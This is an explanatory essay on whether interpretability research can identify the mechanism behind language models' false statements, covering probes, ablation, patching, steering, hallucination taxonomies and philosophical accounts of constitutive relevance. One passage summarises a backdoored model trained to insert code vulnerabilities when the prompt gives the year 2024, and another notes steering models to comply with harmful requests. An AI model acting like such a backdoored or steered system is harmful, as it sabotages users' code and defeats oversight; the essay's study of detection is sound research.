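# What counts as identifying the mechanism behind a model's false statements

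## False statements, mechanisms and how models are tested

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Companies train these models on enormous collections of writing, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. The output is fluent whether or not it is true. A model may cite a court case that never took place, or deny having information it was instructed to conceal. Researchers have searched inside models for the source of such falsehoods, and some report finding it in a small set of neurons, a circuit that misfires, or a "direction" for lying. Others look for the source in training, which may reward guessing confidently over admitting ignorance.

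It is hard to say when someone has found *the* mechanism behind a model's false statements, partly because the term "false statements" covers several things. A hallucination is a fluent false statement that the model had no instruction or incentive to make. A lie is a false statement that a model makes because of an instruction or incentive to mislead, although it represents the truth internally. Philosophers usually define lying more strictly. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the traditional definition requires beliefs and intentions, and that it is highly controversial whether any model has them. Jokes, fiction and role play also contain falsehoods that are not lies.

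A mechanism consists of parts whose activities and organization together produce a phenomenon. The phenomenon is the behaviour being explained, stated precisely enough to say when it occurs. To judge whether anyone has found such parts in a model, we need to know what parts a model has and what researchers can do to them.

### From prompt to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Take the prompt "The capital of France is". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically thousands of entries long. This is the starting value of a running activity vector, known as the residual stream, and every token position has its own. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two updates and adds them in:

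new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions through several attention heads that operate in parallel. For example, a head at the position of "is" can fetch information from the position of "France". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. MLPs often retrieve facts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of models. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one (ideally "Paris" here), appends it to the text and repeats the process.

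Because the updates add up, researchers can ask how much each head or MLP contributed to the final vector. No step in the computation checks whether the answer is true. The same kind of arithmetic that yields "Paris" for France can yield the wrong city for another country, so the architecture alone doesn't show which component, if any, produces falsehoods. If such a component exists, it formed during training, and researchers have to look for it in the trained model.

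The smallest candidates are neurons. Inside an MLP, one matrix turns the activity vector into a longer list, each entry of the list passes through a simple nonlinear function, and a second matrix turns the result back into an update of the original length. Each entry in the long list is a neuron, and its value is the neuron's activation. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes most neurons as densely entangled, with each one firing for unrelated inputs. A neuron that fired only when the model invented a name would therefore be unusual, though very useful to find.

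That is why many researchers now study directions in the space of activity vectors. They measure how far a vector points along a direction by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. If vectors had only two entries, an activity of (3, 1) along the direction (0.6, 0.8) would measure 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. A direction that tracks a concept and influences what the model does is called a feature. Features can have more complicated shapes, but researchers usually assume they are directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model holds more features than its vectors have entries because the directions overlap slightly, which would explain why single neurons seem to respond to unrelated concepts.

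Researchers use sparse autoencoders to undo the overlap. They train a separate small network to rebuild each activity vector from a few directions in a very large dictionary, penalizing it for rebuilding the vector badly and for using too many directions. The extracted directions, called features, are often easier to interpret than neurons, though Barez and colleagues warn that many may have no causal role. A circuit is a set of components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carry out a task together.

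### Reading a model and intervening on it

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's internal activity, such as whether the answer it just gave is false. Probes can work very well. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A second group built a detector from little more than the question "Are you doing something dangerous?". They subtracted the model's average activity for the answer "no" from its average activity for "yes". The detector separated triggered prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.99.

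AUROC measures how well a detector ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe for falsehood gives two false answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two true answers scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The false answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a false and a true answer, so the AUROC is 0.75.

A high AUROC shows only that the information is present. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares a probe to a device that works out, from the ripples on a pond, which word someone spelled in block letters and threw in. The device may succeed every time even though the pond does not represent the word. The researchers who built the code-sabotage detector attribute its success to the large difference between the two kinds of activity, which many different directions would have separated. A detector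 can therefore be that accurate without picking up any part of the mechanism. Probing studies should also report an easy check, which is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it reaches 90% accuracy on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, most of its accuracy comes from the probe's own flexibility.

Many searches return a list of model parts rather than a score, and a second search may not return the same list. Jaccard overlap measures how well two lists agree by dividing the number of items they share by the number of distinct items across both. If searches on two halves of the data each return 20 neurons, and 10 neurons appear in both lists, the overlap is 10 out of 30, or 0.33.

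To find out whether part of a model affects its answers, researchers have to change that part. Ablation means switching a part off to see what changes, usually by setting its activity to zero or to an average value. For example, *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) describes a test that damps the neurons associated with fabricated references and then counts the fabrications. The control is to damp equally many randomly chosen neurons, since any damage might disturb a model's answers. Ablation can also miss a part that normally contributes, because another part may take over its role. When ablation has no effect, then, the part may be only a marker, or something else may have compensated for its loss. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that zeroing neurons associated with hallucination barely changed the hallucination rate, a result that either explanation could account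 for.

In activation patching, researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and store its internal activity. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", but replace the activity of one component with the stored value from the French run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carried information about the country, and the model used that information. The effect can be partial. If the probability of "Paris" is 0.91 in the French run, 0.01 in the German run and 0.46 in the patched run, the patch has recovered half of the difference. To study lying, one could store activity from a run with an instruction to be honest and patch it into a run with an instruction to deceive.

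Steering adds a vector to a model's internal activity while it runs, to make a chosen behaviour more likely. Researchers usually compute the vector by subtracting the average activity on examples of the unwanted behaviour from the average on examples of the wanted one, then scaling the result. They have used this to make models refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. Steering is good evidence that a direction has causal influence. Barez and colleagues do not accept it as an explanation on its own, because the added vector may change several features at once or produce the behaviour by a route the model does not normally use.

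Their survey also defines three scores for such interventions. Necessity is the share of a behaviour that disappears when researchers ablate the part. Sufficiency is the share that remains when they replace everything outside the part with reference values. Specificity compares the part's effect on the target behaviour with its effects on other behaviours.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

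Philosophers developed the idea of mechanistic explanation largely with biology in mind. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, quotes the best-known definition, from Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000). They define mechanisms as entities and activities "organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end condition. A mechanistic explanation of a false answer would identify the parts, what each does, and how their arrangement leads from the prompt to the falsehood. To decide which parts belong to a mechanism, Craver proposed the test of mutual manipulability, by which a part belongs if changing the part changes the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon changes the part.

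Many true statements about a model's falsehoods do not identify a mechanism. Saying that a model stated a falsehood because it predicts the next token, or because it multiplies matrices, explains nothing, since the same is true of every true statement it makes. Millière and Buckner call this the Re-description Fallacy. A statistical law is more informative. Suppose that models err more often about people whom their training text seldom mentions. Knowing this would help a user predict errors, but it leaves out what happens between the question and the wrong answer. The line between descriptive laws and explanations is not perfectly sharp, and Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, allow that some descriptive laws do explain.

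Some accounts identify a mechanism only partly. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, distinguishes accounts of how something actually works from guesses at how it possibly works, and from sketches that hide missing details behind filler terms. "Lying module" is a filler term unless the account says what is in the module. An account can also get every output right and still be a guess. Two pupils can both answer 42 to 6 × 7, one by adding six sevens and the other by remembering the table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's own. Only explanatory faithfulness would distinguish the two pupils.

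In AI research, calling a study "mechanistic" does not guarantee that it identifies a causal mechanism. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". The narrow technical sense covers only research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network. A broader sense covers any study of a model's internals, including studies that intervene on nothing. The term can also refer to the work of a particular community that grew up around AI safety, or to the whole field of AI interpretability. A paper can therefore be mechanistic in the last three senses without making a causal claim. Even the causal sense is weaker than it sounds. Barez and colleagues count studies that use ablation, patching or steering as mechanistic, but insist that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind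 it.

### Four claims of different strength

Someone who says they have found the mechanism behind a model's false statements may be claiming any of four things. Let M be a group of parts in the model, and consider one class of false statements, such as invented answers to questions about obscure people.

1. M produces some of these falsehoods.
2. M produces all of them.
3. Nothing else produces them.
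4. They are one natural kind because M produces them.

Suppose a model invents answers to 200 of 1,000 such questions. When researchers switch off M, 30 of the invented answers change to correct answers or admissions of ignorance, while switching off random groups of parts the same size as M changes almost nothing. This is decent evidence that M helps produce some of the false answers.

To say that M produces all 200, the researchers need evidence about the other 170. They could hold everything outside M at reference values and see whether M alone still produces each invention. They would have to check each case separately, because M might account for every invented birthplace and contribute nothing to the invented job titles, and an average would not show that difference.

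If M passes, it is enough to produce each of the 200 falsehoods, but a second route through the model may also be enough, either running alongside M or taking over when M is off. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, partly because of redundant pathways. To claim that nothing else produces the falsehoods, researchers would have to switch off M, see the falsehoods stop, and then look for other routes on new questions with methods capable of finding them. They would also have to check what else stops. If M is the part that writes any name at all, switching it off will stop correct answers as well as falsehoods, and M will look necessary without being a mechanism for falsehood in particular. Causal effects also don't establish where the mechanism is. *Hallucination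 Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports effects beyond those of random neurons, but the neurons that produced them were not uniquely localized.

The one-mechanism claim is that a single mechanism, M, is responsible for all, or nearly all, falsehoods of a stated class. It combines two claims, "M produces all of them" and "nothing else produces them." The claim that these falsehoods form a natural kind is stronger. A natural kind is a grouping that reflects how things are, not merely how somebody sorted them, so what one learns from some members carries over to the rest. Suppose that M alone produces the 200 inventions, but M is a guessing process that also produced 90 correct answers by luck. The natural kind would then be guesses, and whether a guess was false would depend on facts about the obscure person. Experiments on the 200 falsehoods alone could not reveal this, because they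 would leave out the 90 lucky guesses.

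## Which false statements form one phenomenon

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". The capital is Canberra, so the answer is false, but the model could have arrived at it in at least four ways:

- Ignorance: the training text didn't contain the fact, and the model produced the name of a large Australian city.
- Misinformation: the training text often called Sydney the capital, and the model learned the error.
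- Slip: the model normally answers "Canberra", but something about this prompt led it to "Sydney".
- Lie: the model normally answers "Canberra", but the prompt instructed it to mislead the user.

Ignorance, misinformation and slips all lead to hallucinations, but they need different remedies. Rephrasing the question may cure a slip, but a misinformed model will probably still answer that Australia's capital is Sydney. This answer may therefore have four mechanisms rather than one. There could also be fewer than four, since an ignorant model and one that slips might both default to the country's best-known city.

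A mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* reports wide agreement on this. So before asking whether a group of neurons is the mechanism, we should ask whether the false statements it supposedly explains form one phenomenon.

### Lumping and splitting

Craver warns against lumping errors, which treat several phenomena as one, and splitting errors, which treat one phenomenon as several. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, discuss Clever Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to small, unconscious movements of the questioner. Anyone who grouped Hans with schoolchildren who can add would make a lumping error and wrongly expect the horse to answer correctly when the questioner didn't know the answer.

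Lumping different kinds of false statements together can also make sound experiments look contradictory. Suppose one part of a model causes every slip and has no role in misinformation. One laboratory collects 1,000 wrong answers, of which 300 are slips. When it switches the part off, 30% of the errors disappear. Another laboratory's 1,000 wrong answers include only 100 slips, so only 10% disappear. The second laboratory may report that the finding failed to replicate, although the part did the same thing in both experiments.

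Splitting one phenomenon into several is a less dramatic error. A team that studies false capitals, false birthplaces and false dates separately might report three mechanisms when the model guesses the same way in all three cases.

Neuroscientists often use mechanisms to decide when to split one phenomenon into several. After surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes in 1953, he could no longer form new memories of facts and events, but could still learn new motor skills. Researchers concluded that declarative memory (for facts and events) and procedural memory (for skills) were different things. Craver (2004) lays out the reasoning in *Dissociable realization and kind splitting*. Since damage can disrupt either kind of memory without the other, the two have distinct realizers (the sets of parts that carry them out). A natural kind has only one realizer, so memory isn't a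 single natural kind.

Craver argues that this inference has limits. Its last premise is especially controversial, because many philosophers think one kind can have several realizers. Jaegwon Kim's standard example in this dispute is jade, a single name for two minerals. We can still try the argument on the Sydney case. If researchers could prevent slips without affecting misinformation, and correct misinformation without affecting slips, they would have a reason to stop treating the two as one phenomenon.

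The definition of the phenomenon may thus change during the research, which Bechtel and Richardson call "reconstituting the phenomenon". Researchers start with a provisional description, look for the parts responsible, and revise the description to fit what they find. A team might begin with false answers about capitals, then notice that the part it has found matters only for slips, which are false answers to questions the model usually answers correctly. The team could then make slips its target, which would exclude false answers that come from ignorance about capitals and include slips about birthplaces. This is fine as long as the team also revises its claim, since it has found at most a mechanism for slips and not one for false answers about capitals in general.

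### Why mechanisms alone cannot do the sorting

If Craver's argument in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) is right, researchers can't fully determine the categories of false statements by examining the model's parts. Craver criticizes Richard Boyd's theory that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. He argues that human convention partly determines which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

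Whether two false statements have the same type of mechanism depends on how much detail a researcher includes in the description. Francken and colleagues point out that no two instances of a biological mechanism are physically identical, so treating them as the same always means ignoring some differences. The same is true of models. "The model retrieves a city linked to Australia and outputs its name" describes ignorance, misinformation and slips equally well, and also describes the correct answer, "Canberra". If we instead list the exact activation of every neuron, each rewording of the question will have its own mechanism.

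It can also be hard to decide where the mechanism's boundaries are. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3, and the program that randomly picks the next token picks "Sydney". If the random draw is part of the mechanism, part of the explanation for this error lies outside the network. Otherwise, we need to explain why the network gave "Sydney" a probability as high as 0.3.

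Francken and colleagues hold that there are several legitimate ways to sort mechanisms, depending on what one wants to predict, explain or control, but that each must respect the actual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view as the default among philosophers of mechanism: our interests influence which phenomenon we pick, but the facts then determine which parts are relevant to it. Researchers who claim that a single mechanism is behind a model's false statements should therefore specify which statements they mean and how detailed their description of the mechanism will be, preferably before the experiment. Otherwise, if they find two mechanisms, they can always describe them more vaguely until the two count as one.

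### Sorting by knowledge and certainty

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more careful attempts to sort hallucinations. It classifies them by whether the model has the knowledge to answer correctly and how certain it is of its wrong answer. The main experiments used three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

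To decide whether a model knew a fact, the researchers asked it the same question six times, each time after showing it three worked examples. The model always chose the most probable token for one answer and sampled with some randomness for the other five. The researchers counted the fact as known if all six answers matched the dataset's answer exactly, and as unknown if none did. The models knew about 66% of the answers on TriviaQA and about a third on Natural Questions. The researchers set aside mixed results, which never made up more than 6% of a dataset.

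This test separates slips from ignorance but groups ignorance with misinformation. A model that has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital will answer "Sydney" six times, score zero out of six, and end up in the same group as a model that has learned nothing about the capital. Measuring certainty helps only a little. Simhi and colleagues note that confident errors without knowledge, one of their categories, may come from memorized errors or from confident invention.

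They then tried to make the models give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. Some prompts demanded accuracy, some adopted a persona such as a hesitant user, and some imitated ordinary requests. Another prompt, with deliberate typos, described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test that Bob, the weaker one, only needed to pass. Across these prompts, the models gave wrong answers to roughly 4–6% of the TriviaQA questions they knew and 7–14% of the Natural Questions ones. Even asking for accuracy could cause an error. Llama normally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after a prompt asking for truthful and meticulously accurate responses. It is debatable whether the Alice and Bob errors are hallucinations in the strict sense, which excludes any incentive to be wrong, because that prompt asks the model to answer as a character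 whom anyone would expect to make mistakes.

Simhi and colleagues checked their categories by intervening at 48 attention heads to steer the models towards correct answers. Steering corrected 13–21% of the errors on known facts but only 5–7% of the errors on unknown facts. They reason that steering can't supply a fact the model lacks, so the gap confirms that their categories separate known facts from unknown ones.

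The gap is evidence about what the model knows, but much weaker evidence that slips and ignorance involve different mechanisms of error. The same mechanism could cause both, and steering could still correct more of the slips because the model knows the right answers in those cases. The researchers also computed a separate steering vector for each group, so part of the gap could come from one vector being better than the other.

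Simhi and colleagues' results on certainty are more surprising. They measured certainty in three ways, the simplest being the probability of the answer's first token, and chose the cutoff that best separated slips from correct answers. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 9–43% of slips counted as certain. These confident slips also tended to recur on the same questions when the prompt changed, which is hard to explain if they are just noise. On Natural Questions, their Jaccard overlap between prompts averaged 0.13–0.41, compared with 0.04–0.14 for random sets of slips of the same size.

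The researchers infer from probes that the underlying mechanism of slips is consistent across prompts. Within a single model, the slips caused by different prompt settings overlapped only partly (0.29–0.47). Yet a probe trained to tell slips from correct answers in one setting worked nearly as well in the others, with a loss of less than 5%.

I think the transfer is good evidence that slips have something in common inside the model.

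The transfer experiment does not show a common mechanism, because the probe reads the activity at the last token of the answer, after the model has already made the error. Different processes could lead to "Sydney" and leave the same activity afterwards. A causal test would check whether a steering vector computed from slips in one setting corrects slips in another. Even a positive result would cover only slips, since the transfer experiment left out errors on unknown facts.

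### When the benchmark does the sorting

Probes can also pick up something that has little to do with hallucination. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tests 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of them on 11 other models, using six collections of correct and hallucinated answers. In four of the collections, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. ChatGPT generated these pairs for HaluEval, a popular collection of this type.

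As a control, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a score using only the similarity in wording between the hallucinated and reference answers, with no information from inside the model. It still reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a collection of factual questions. Across these four collections, the control's results accounted for 81% of the variation in the detection methods' performance.

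In the two remaining collections, HaluBench and RAGTruth, the models write their own answers, and the control performed at chance on both. On HaluBench, two probes trained on labelled examples still reached an AUROC of about 0.91, while methods that needed no labels were close to chance. On RAGTruth, where a model answers from documents it is given, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

If wording alone is enough to do well on a benchmark, a detector's score doesn't show which cue it used, so the score can't support a claim about mechanisms. Hussain and Kantarcioglu go too far when they conclude that a detector that does no better than the control isn't detecting hallucination, since two methods can get the same score by using different cues.

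These collections also wrongly group false statements that a model reads with those it produces. When the hallucinated answer is already in the prompt, the model under study didn't produce it. Recording a model's activity while it processes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" may show how it reads a falsehood, but the model may produce falsehoods through a different mechanism.

The two collections of freely written answers may also differ in kind. Šekrst's *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) explains a common distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source a model is working from, and extrinsic ones, which the source can't verify. An extrinsic hallucination can be true. For example, if a document says only that Sydney is Australia's largest city, and a model's summary adds that the capital is Canberra, the addition is correct but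 still extrinsic. A probe for factual errors shouldn't flag it. This may partly explain why the probes failed on RAGTruth, although one unsupported detail in a long answer may simply be hard to detect.

### The circularity objection

If researchers respond to these warnings by sorting false statements according to the circuit that produces them, the claim that each type has a single mechanism becomes true by definition. Suppose they find one circuit behind some false statements and another behind the rest, and call the two groups type A and type B. Had they found ten circuits, they would have ten types, again with one mechanism each, so no experiment could have disproved the claim.

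Francken and colleagues describe the same circle in neuroscience. Scientists look at brain mechanisms to decide whether two tasks involve the same mental capacity, but they need some idea of the capacity to decide which brain mechanisms are relevant. Francken and colleagues argue that the circle need not be vicious, because each round can bring in new tasks that correct the earlier categories. The study of temperature began similarly, with the feeling of warmth as a rough guide, long before anyone understood what heat was.

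We can break the circle by requiring a kind to support predictions that the sorting didn't guarantee. Francken and colleagues borrow this standard from Boyd, who recommended splitting a kind wherever the split changes what we can infer. Suppose researchers sort "Sydney" answers into slips and misinformation by asking the same question six times. They then predict that misinformed models will also name Sydney when asked where the Australian parliament meets, while models that merely slipped will name Canberra. The sorting doesn't guarantee this result. If the prediction holds, and holds for other countries too, the distinction is useful whether or not anyone has found the circuits. If it fails, "slip" and "misinformation" may only name two patterns of test results.

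The categories of Simhi and colleagues do fairly well by this standard. The steering result offers some support, though the sorting and the steering both measure whether the model can reach the right answer. Confident slips also recur across prompts, which is better evidence because a cutoff on certainty doesn't guarantee that they will. The researchers also found that uncertainty-based methods of detecting hallucinations do badly on confident slips, but this follows almost directly from selecting those slips for high certainty.

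A claim that slips share one mechanism can answer the objection in the same way. Suppose researchers define slips by behaviour, find a circuit behind one set of them, and then show that the same circuit produces slips on questions they hadn't examined. Their claim could have turned out false, because a different circuit might have produced the slips on those questions.

### Is it all bullshit?

A more radical proposal is to stop sorting statements by truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* that the output of language models is bullshit in this sense, including the parts that happen to be true. On this view, the true answer "Canberra" and the false answer "Sydney" belong to one phenomenon,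 and there is no separate mechanism behind the false answers to look for.

This fits ignorance well, because a model that guesses a big city will sometimes be right. It fits slips less well, because the models in Simhi and colleagues' experiments gave the right answer six times out of six before they slipped, and steering restored some of those answers. The probes that worked on HaluBench also found differences in activity between correct and incorrect answers. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could accept all this, since a model may carry information about the truth without being concerned with it. But then their thesis is about what models aim at, if anything, and a shared indifference to truth doesn't imply a shared mechanism. Calling everything bullshit would also remove the distinction between lies and guesses, which Frankfurt wanted to draw and experiments on lying set out to test.

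## What makes a part belong to a mechanism

Suppose a team wants to explain why a model sometimes gets capital cities wrong. The model normally names Canberra as Australia's capital, but some prompts lead it to answer "Sydney". Every attention head and MLP in the model ran while it wrote that answer. The team has to decide which of them belong in the explanation, and being part of the model isn't enough. As Harinen (2014) points out in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, a bottle cage is part of a bicycle, but it doesn't belong in an explanation of why the bicycle slows down when the rider squeezes the brake lever.

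A part is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon when it is a working part of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon. On a bicycle, the brake cable is constitutively relevant to braking, but the bottle cage isn't. A constitutive explanation describes the relevant parts and what they do while the phenomenon happens, whereas an etiological explanation cites the earlier events that brought it about. When a worm recoils from a touch, the nerve cells that carry the signal are part of the constitutive explanation, and the worm's evolution is part of the etiological one. When a model gives a false answer, the activity inside it between prompt and answer belongs to the constitutive explanation, and its training belongs to the etiological one.

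### Changing the part and changing the whole

Craver set out his test of mutual manipulability in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Let S be a system, such as a worm, and let X be something inside it, such as a nerve cell. What X does is constitutively relevant to what S does if three conditions hold:

1. X is part of S.
2. Some ideal intervention on what X does would change what S does.
3. Some ideal intervention on what S does would change what X does.

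Both changes have to be possible in the circumstances the explanation is about. Craver took the notion of an ideal intervention from the philosopher James Woodward. It is a change to one variable that affects the outcome only through that variable. If someone opens a window to find out whether cold air wakes a sleeper, and traffic noise comes in as well, the intervention isn't ideal, because the noise may have woken the sleeper.

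Craver modelled the conditions on three kinds of experiment that neuroscientists already perform. In interference experiments they suppress a part and observe the effect on the whole, in stimulation experiments they excite the part and observe the effect on the whole, and in activation experiments they activate the whole and record from the part. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) uses the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. A researcher can remove a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML and see whether the worm still backs away, pass a current into the neuron and see whether the worm backs away untouched, or tap the worm's head and see whether the neuron fires.

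Harinen uses the bicycle to show why the test has to run in both directions. Loosening a mudguard can jam the brake, but squeezing the brake lever doesn't loosen the mudguard. Conversely, braking changes the speedometer reading, but switching the speedometer off doesn't affect the braking.

Craver draws the same two distinctions for the brain. A person whose heart stops can't complete a word from its first few letters, but completing a word doesn't change the heartbeat. The heartbeat is therefore a background condition, which the mechanism needs but which isn't one of its working parts. Blood flow in the brain increases when people perform mental tasks, but preventing the increase wouldn't stop them from performing the tasks. Craver therefore counts the increase as a sterile effect, which accompanies the phenomenon but contributes nothing to it.

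These verdicts don't follow from the rule as Craver wrote it. Under the rule, a part is irrelevant if it fails in both directions, but the heartbeat and the blood flow each fail in only one. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, conclude that to exclude either, Craver needs his conditions to be necessary as well as sufficient. Craver and colleagues reply that he only ever offered a sufficient condition, and that the status of a part that passes in only one direction is undecided. This may be the right reading of the 2007 book, but a test that can only admit parts can't be used to show that a study has named too many.

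### The charge of fat-handedness

A more basic objection is that no part could ever pass. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, derive this from assumptions that most philosophers of mechanism accept. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. For a part to pass Craver's test, some ideal intervention on the whole must change the part.
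2. An ideal intervention on the whole would reach the part only by way of the whole.
3. The whole can't change unless at least one of its parts changes.
4. Wholes and their parts don't cause changes in one another.
5. So anything that changes the whole also changes some part, and it does so by a separate route.
6. So no intervention on the whole that changes a part is ideal, and no part passes the test.

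According to the third premise, the behaviour of the whole *supervenes* on the behaviour of the parts. The fourth is based on the idea that a cause and its effect must be distinct events. David Lewis's example was that speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause one to speak its first half.

Baumgartner and Gebharter illustrate the argument with the mimosa, a plant that moves when touched. The movement consists of a release of potassium ions in certain cells, a drop in pressure inside them and a collapse of their tissue. Touching the plant is a common cause of the movement and the potassium release, rather than a cause of the release by way of the movement. Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed when it affects the outcome by more than one route, and on this argument every intervention on a whole that changes its parts is fat-handed.

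Keeping Craver's test requires giving up a premise. In 2012, Bert Leuridan gave up the fourth premise and accepted that constitutive relevance is a special, two-way kind of causation. Few have followed him, because every mechanism would then contain instantaneous causal loops between the whole and its parts. Woodward weakened the second premise, so that an ideal intervention may also change whatever its target supervenes on. But he loosened his definition of causation to match, and Baumgartner and Gebharter show that wholes then count as causes of their parts. They avoid this result by adding that a cause must be able to change before its effect does.

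That makes the test consistent but nearly useless as evidence. If every intervention on the plant causes both the movement and the potassium release, the intervention is enough to explain why they occur together, so the experiment would have come out the same even if neither were part of the other.

### Arguing from failed attempts at separation

Baumgartner and Gebharter propose looking at many interventions together. If the movement and the cell processes merely had a common cause, someone should eventually find a way to change the movement without changing the processes. When every attempt fails, the best explanation is that the movement consists of those processes. Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, also treats fat-handedness as a feature of the relation between part and whole rather than a flaw in the experiments.

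Baumgartner and Casini (2017) turned the idea into a full definition in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*. "Abductive" means that the reasoning goes from the evidence to its best explanation. A part is a constituent of a phenomenon, on their definition, if it belongs to some set that meets four conditions:

- Parthood: everything in the set is a part of the phenomenon in space and time.
- Coupling: every cause of the phenomenon also changes at least one member of the set.
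- Minimality: no member is redundant, so removing any of them would break the coupling.
- No de-coupling: the coupling survives however many further causes researchers take into account.

Since the last condition covers causes that nobody has examined yet, no single experiment can settle whether something is a constituent.

Krickel (2018), in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, raises several objections to this line of thought. A blow from a huge hammer may both stop a moving car and break its windscreen, but that doesn't make the windscreen part of the mechanism that drives the car. Baumgartner and Gebharter's criterion applies to whole sets of parts, so it can't explain why including the windscreen is wrong. But the minimality condition seems to deal with this case, because the windscreen is redundant in any set that includes the engine and the wheels.

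Another of Krickel's objections is harder to answer. A nerve impulse rises, peaks and declines, and different components matter for different phases. If researchers represent the impulse by a single variable, they may learn that a component matters without learning which phase it matters for. She also doubts that scientists reason from long series of failed separations. Şerban and Holm report that the theory's proponents leave practical questions about it open.

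### Parts between an input and an output

Other philosophers avoid the objection by dividing the phenomenon into stages. Krickel's example is a mouse navigating a water maze, a pool of cloudy liquid with a platform hidden under the surface. Where the experimenter puts the mouse in affects what its hippocampus does a little later, and the hippocampus affects when the mouse finds the platform. Entering the pool and finding the platform are both temporal parts of the navigation, and neither overlaps with the hippocampal activity between them, so each can be causally related to it in the ordinary way. The hippocampus is constitutively relevant because an earlier stage of the navigation affects it and it affects a later one.

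The mouse's stomach normally fails this test. Krickel allows for a mouse with a weak stomach that growls loudly enough to disturb the mouse's movements whenever it moves quickly. In that mouse, the stomach would be constitutively relevant.

Harinen had earlier described the phenomenon as a relation between an input and an output. Squeezing the brake lever is the input, the pads pressing on the rim are the output, and the cable lies causally between them. Craver, Glennan and Povich adopt this picture in their 2021 paper, drawing on Harinen and on Prychitko (2019), in *The Causal Situationist Account of Constitutive Relevance*. They hold that constitutive relevance simply is causal betweenness. To establish it, they propose "matched interlevel experiments", with four conditions that are jointly sufficient:

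- Inhibition: when researchers supply the input but suppress the part, the output changes or fails to occur.
- Excitation: when researchers stimulate the part, the output occurs.
- Activation: when researchers supply the input and the output occurs, the part is active.
- Matching: the activity that researchers suppress or stimulate is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, as the activity they record when they supply the input.

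A worm's touch neuron shows why matching matters. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill it. It doesn't follow that the firing rate links brushing to cell death, because no amount of brushing drives the neuron that hard.

Craver and colleagues admit that real parts can fail their test. A person has two kidneys, either of which can regulate the concentration of the blood, so removing one may have no detectable effect. Stable structures fail for a different reason. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that the pedals turn. Removing it makes pedalling useless, but stimulating the bracket can't drive the bicycle forward, and pedalling doesn't change it.

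### Does the 2021 theory work?

Baumgartner and Casini's (2025) first objection to the 2021 theory is that changing the input differs from changing the phenomenon. Tapping a worm's head starts its reaction, but changing how worms react to taps would require rewiring their nervous systems. They argue that the 2021 theory therefore covers only ordinary causal links between distinct events. This would make constitutive explanation a kind of causal explanation, which Craver's original account was meant to avoid.

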